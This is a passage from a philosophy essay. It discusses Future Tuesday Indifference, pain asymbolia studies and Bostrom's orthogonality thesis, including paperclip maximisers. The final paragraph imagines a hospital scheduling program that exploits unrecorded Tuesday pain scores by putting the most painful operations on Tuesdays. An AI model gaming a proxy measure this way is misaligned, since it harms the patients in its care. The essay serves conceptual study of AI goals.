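- **A drug that will remove any detachment he feels on Tuesday.** A man who was counting on not minding will switch to Wednesday once he knows that he will get the drug. The indifferent man will not. This borrows from the experience machine in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*.
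- **A chance to cancel just after midnight on Tuesday.** If he has passed the other tests, this one shows which version of the preference he has, since the tensed man will pay to cancel and the tenseless man won't.

A sceptic could still invent a belief to explain each answer. Perhaps the man thinks that a spirit will compensate him for all his pain on Tuesdays. But then he would prefer an agonising Tuesday operation to a mild one. If the compensation were the same however much he suffered, he would prefer the mild one. So the sceptic has to say that the man expects compensation that exactly makes up for whatever he suffers. That belief is stranger than the indifference, so a charitable interpreter should accept the indifference instead. The man can also tell us that he is indifferent, which is some evidence if his other answers make sense.

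So the Tuesday man could convince even an interpreter who starts by presuming that no such person exists. He is also an easier case than many other strange agents, because his preference is normal six days out of seven, which gives the interpreter plenty of ordinary behaviour to work from.

The preference for naturalness also offers only limited protection against paperclip maximisers, because it counts against contrived goals but not against pointless or cruel ones. "As many paperclips as possible" is a simpler goal than "no pain, except that Tuesdays don't count". Charity also requires an interpreter to consider what it would be reasonable to want after a given history, but if engineers built a machine to make paperclips and rewarded it for nothing else, the interpreter would not be surprised to find that it wanted paperclips.

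If Lewis is right, "more or less any final goal" must exclude some goals. Suppose we say that a machine wants paperclips except in some circumstance it couldn't represent, and nothing about how it works gives the exception any role. Then we have no reason to include the exception, and the machine simply wants paperclips. Bostrom can exclude such goals without weakening his thesis, because they make no difference to what any machine would do.

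### Foreseeing agony without minding

On Parfit's account, agony is bad because the person in it dislikes the sensation. If disliking it is part of what agony is, then "he was in agony and didn't mind" may be a contradiction, and people might miss it because they are thinking only of the injury. This problem doesn't arise for the tensed man, who is indifferent to Tuesday's agony only on Monday, before it starts.

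A critic could reply that nobody fully understands on Monday what Tuesday's agony will be like unless the thought of it repels him. But people often fully understand past agony and don't mind it now. Parfit's hospital patient knows what agony is, yet he hopes to learn that ten hours of it are behind him. The Tuesday man remembers previous Tuesdays and dreads the same agony when it is due on a Wednesday, so it is hard to say what he has failed to understand.

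The tenseless man is less clearly possible, because he is supposed not to mind Tuesday's agony even while he is in it. Some relevant medical evidence comes from pain asymbolia, a rare condition that Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel first described in 1928. People with the condition, which usually follows damage to the brain around the insula, react very little or very strangely to injury. Some smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and hold out another part of the body for more.

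Griffith and Kind (2023) review the clinical reports in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*. The most careful study, published by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues in 1988, included only alert, cooperative patients who had no dementia and could still perceive pain. Six qualified. The researchers pinched and pricked the patients, applied heat, bent their joints too far and squeezed their Achilles tendons. They also threatened the patients with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients hardly flinched, and none got angry.

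Three of the six also took a test of when a stimulus began to hurt and when it became unbearable. On average, they first called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five people without the condition. Berthier's team did not consider this difference significant, though with so few people a real difference would have been hard to detect. The gap between "painful" and "unbearable" was more than seven times as wide in the patients as in the others. In a 1937 report, one patient said of a painful stimulus that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

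The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought such patients have pain without painfulness. As Aydede puts it in a review of Grahek's book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, they feel pain but are not in pain. Grahek concluded that ordinary pain combines a sensation with an emotional response that moves us to act, and that brain damage can remove the response and leave the sensation.

Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that Grahek misdescribed the condition. In his view the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their own bodies, which would explain why they ignore threats as well as injuries. Griffith and Kind describe how this fits his wider theory that a pain is a kind of command from the body, such as an order to keep weight off an ankle. On this theory, the patient is like someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop!" and doesn't realise the order is meant for him. David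 Bain agrees that the patients no longer care about their bodies, but infers that their pains are not unpleasant in the first place.

Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients are in pain. The woman whom Grahek quotes as saying that a pinprick hurt was answering a leading question, and she went on to say that she didn't know what it was and that maybe it was her heart. In a 1948 study, two patients insisted that the pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Many patients also had trouble understanding speech, so it is risky to rely heavily on their choice of words.

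In *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, Duval and Klein (2025) accept that the reports are few and ambiguous but think that Griffith and Kind go too far. Some patients had no trouble with language and did call their experiences pain. Anyone whose pains had changed so much might be unsure how to describe them, and patients who never report pain may simply have a different condition. Duval and Klein also point to more common cases. Patients on morphine often say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them, and by some estimates as many as 70% of people have had an episode of depersonalisation, in which they feel detached from their own experiences. They admit that the evidence from such cases is messy too, since the morphine patients are very high when they give their reports. They leave open whether asymbolia is a specific deficit or the extreme end of something broader. In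 *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, Klein and Duval use the history of the condition to address the same question.

Hardly any of these interpretations would make the tenseless man a real case of not minding agony. If he is like the patients as Grahek describes them, he has a sensation on Tuesdays without the part that makes it awful. If Bain is right, his pain isn't unpleasant, and if Griffith and Kind are right, it may not be pain. In all these cases he is like Indy, and merely chooses a day on which he won't suffer. He would really not mind agony only if a pain could be thoroughly unpleasant and leave him with no wish to be rid of it. Bain reads Klein as saying that the patients are in this state, but disagrees, partly because they don't even grimace.

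The tenseless version may therefore not describe a possible person, if it requires him to be in agony and calm about it. The purer version, in which a false belief about the date is enough to bring the suffering back, survives this objection, because the man can be in real agony on a Tuesday when somebody has deceived him. So does the tensed man. But his case and that of the asymbolic patients don't support each other. The patients ignore a threatened slap, but if slaps don't bother them, they are just predicting their own reactions correctly. Their indifference isn't tied to a particular day, and they don't later wish they had ducked.

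This barely weakens Bostrom's thesis. At worst, he has to exclude agents that are not motivated by a state that, by its nature, motivates whoever is in it, and he already excludes a few goals that conflict with how the agent itself works. A scheduling program that feels nothing can forecast a patient's agony and give it no weight, whatever the truth about asymbolia.

The patients might even support Armstrong's argument that if any human being has ever had some goal, however pathological, then people who could build a human-level AI could build one with the same goal. The range he has in mind includes saints, serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. If Klein is right, we can add people who stopped caring about their bodies and remained alert and polite. Duval and Klein note that, on the strictest approach to neuropsychology, one well-documented case is enough to show that two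 abilities are separable. But these cases show only that ordinary intelligence can survive the loss of a basic concern. Nobody has suggested that the patients were unusually clever, and their doctors left out anyone who was demented or confused.

### The brilliant creationist

Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger who expects enough intelligence to end the preference, also objects to arguing from imagined agents. We can imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, and some very clever humans are creationists. But nobody expects a superintelligent machine to be a creationist, because a machine that can reason in general will work out that evolution happened. So being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, or a brilliant man indifferent to future Tuesdays, doesn't tell us what to expect.

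He is right that an imagined case doesn't show how often such cases would occur. But the comparison doesn't undermine Bostrom's claim about what is possible. If clever creationists are possible, then intelligence doesn't logically guarantee a true belief about the origin of species, and similarly it might not guarantee a sensible attitude to Tuesdays.

The creationist is also hard to imagine in detail. He is supposed to reason perfectly about genetics, fossils and the age of rocks, which provide most of the evidence for evolution. When he considers the leg bones inside a whale, he must either reason badly about them or start to suspect that evolution is true. The Tuesday man can be described in detail without this problem, unless his knowledge about pain supports the conclusion that he should care about pain on Tuesdays, as the fossils support evolution. Realists disagree about whether a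 good enough reasoner would have to draw that conclusion.

Someone could repair the example with a creationist who thinks God made the world recently and planted all the evidence for evolution. He makes the same predictions as a biologist, so he is no less intelligent in Bostrom's sense, and he is a much closer match for the Tuesday man. We still wouldn't expect a superintelligent machine to agree with him, because good reasoners avoid needless complications and the planted evidence is an enormous one.

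A subjectivist will say that nothing similar counts against ignoring Tuesdays. The exception does make a goal more complicated, but we value simplicity in a theory because we hope it will lead us to the truth, and for a subjectivist there is no truth for a final goal to match. AIXI favours simple theories but not simple goals. The processes that give agents their goals might tend to produce simple ones, which would make Tuesday exceptions rare, but this would be no reason to expect paperclip maximisers to be rare, since their goal is simple.

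How often strange goals arise depends on how agents acquire their goals, which need not involve any reasoning about what is worth wanting. Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling program to minimize patients' recorded pain, but nobody records pain scores on Tuesdays because the clerk who enters them is off. The program would learn to schedule the most painful operations on Tuesdays. Even perfect forecasts of the patients' pain would not change that schedule.
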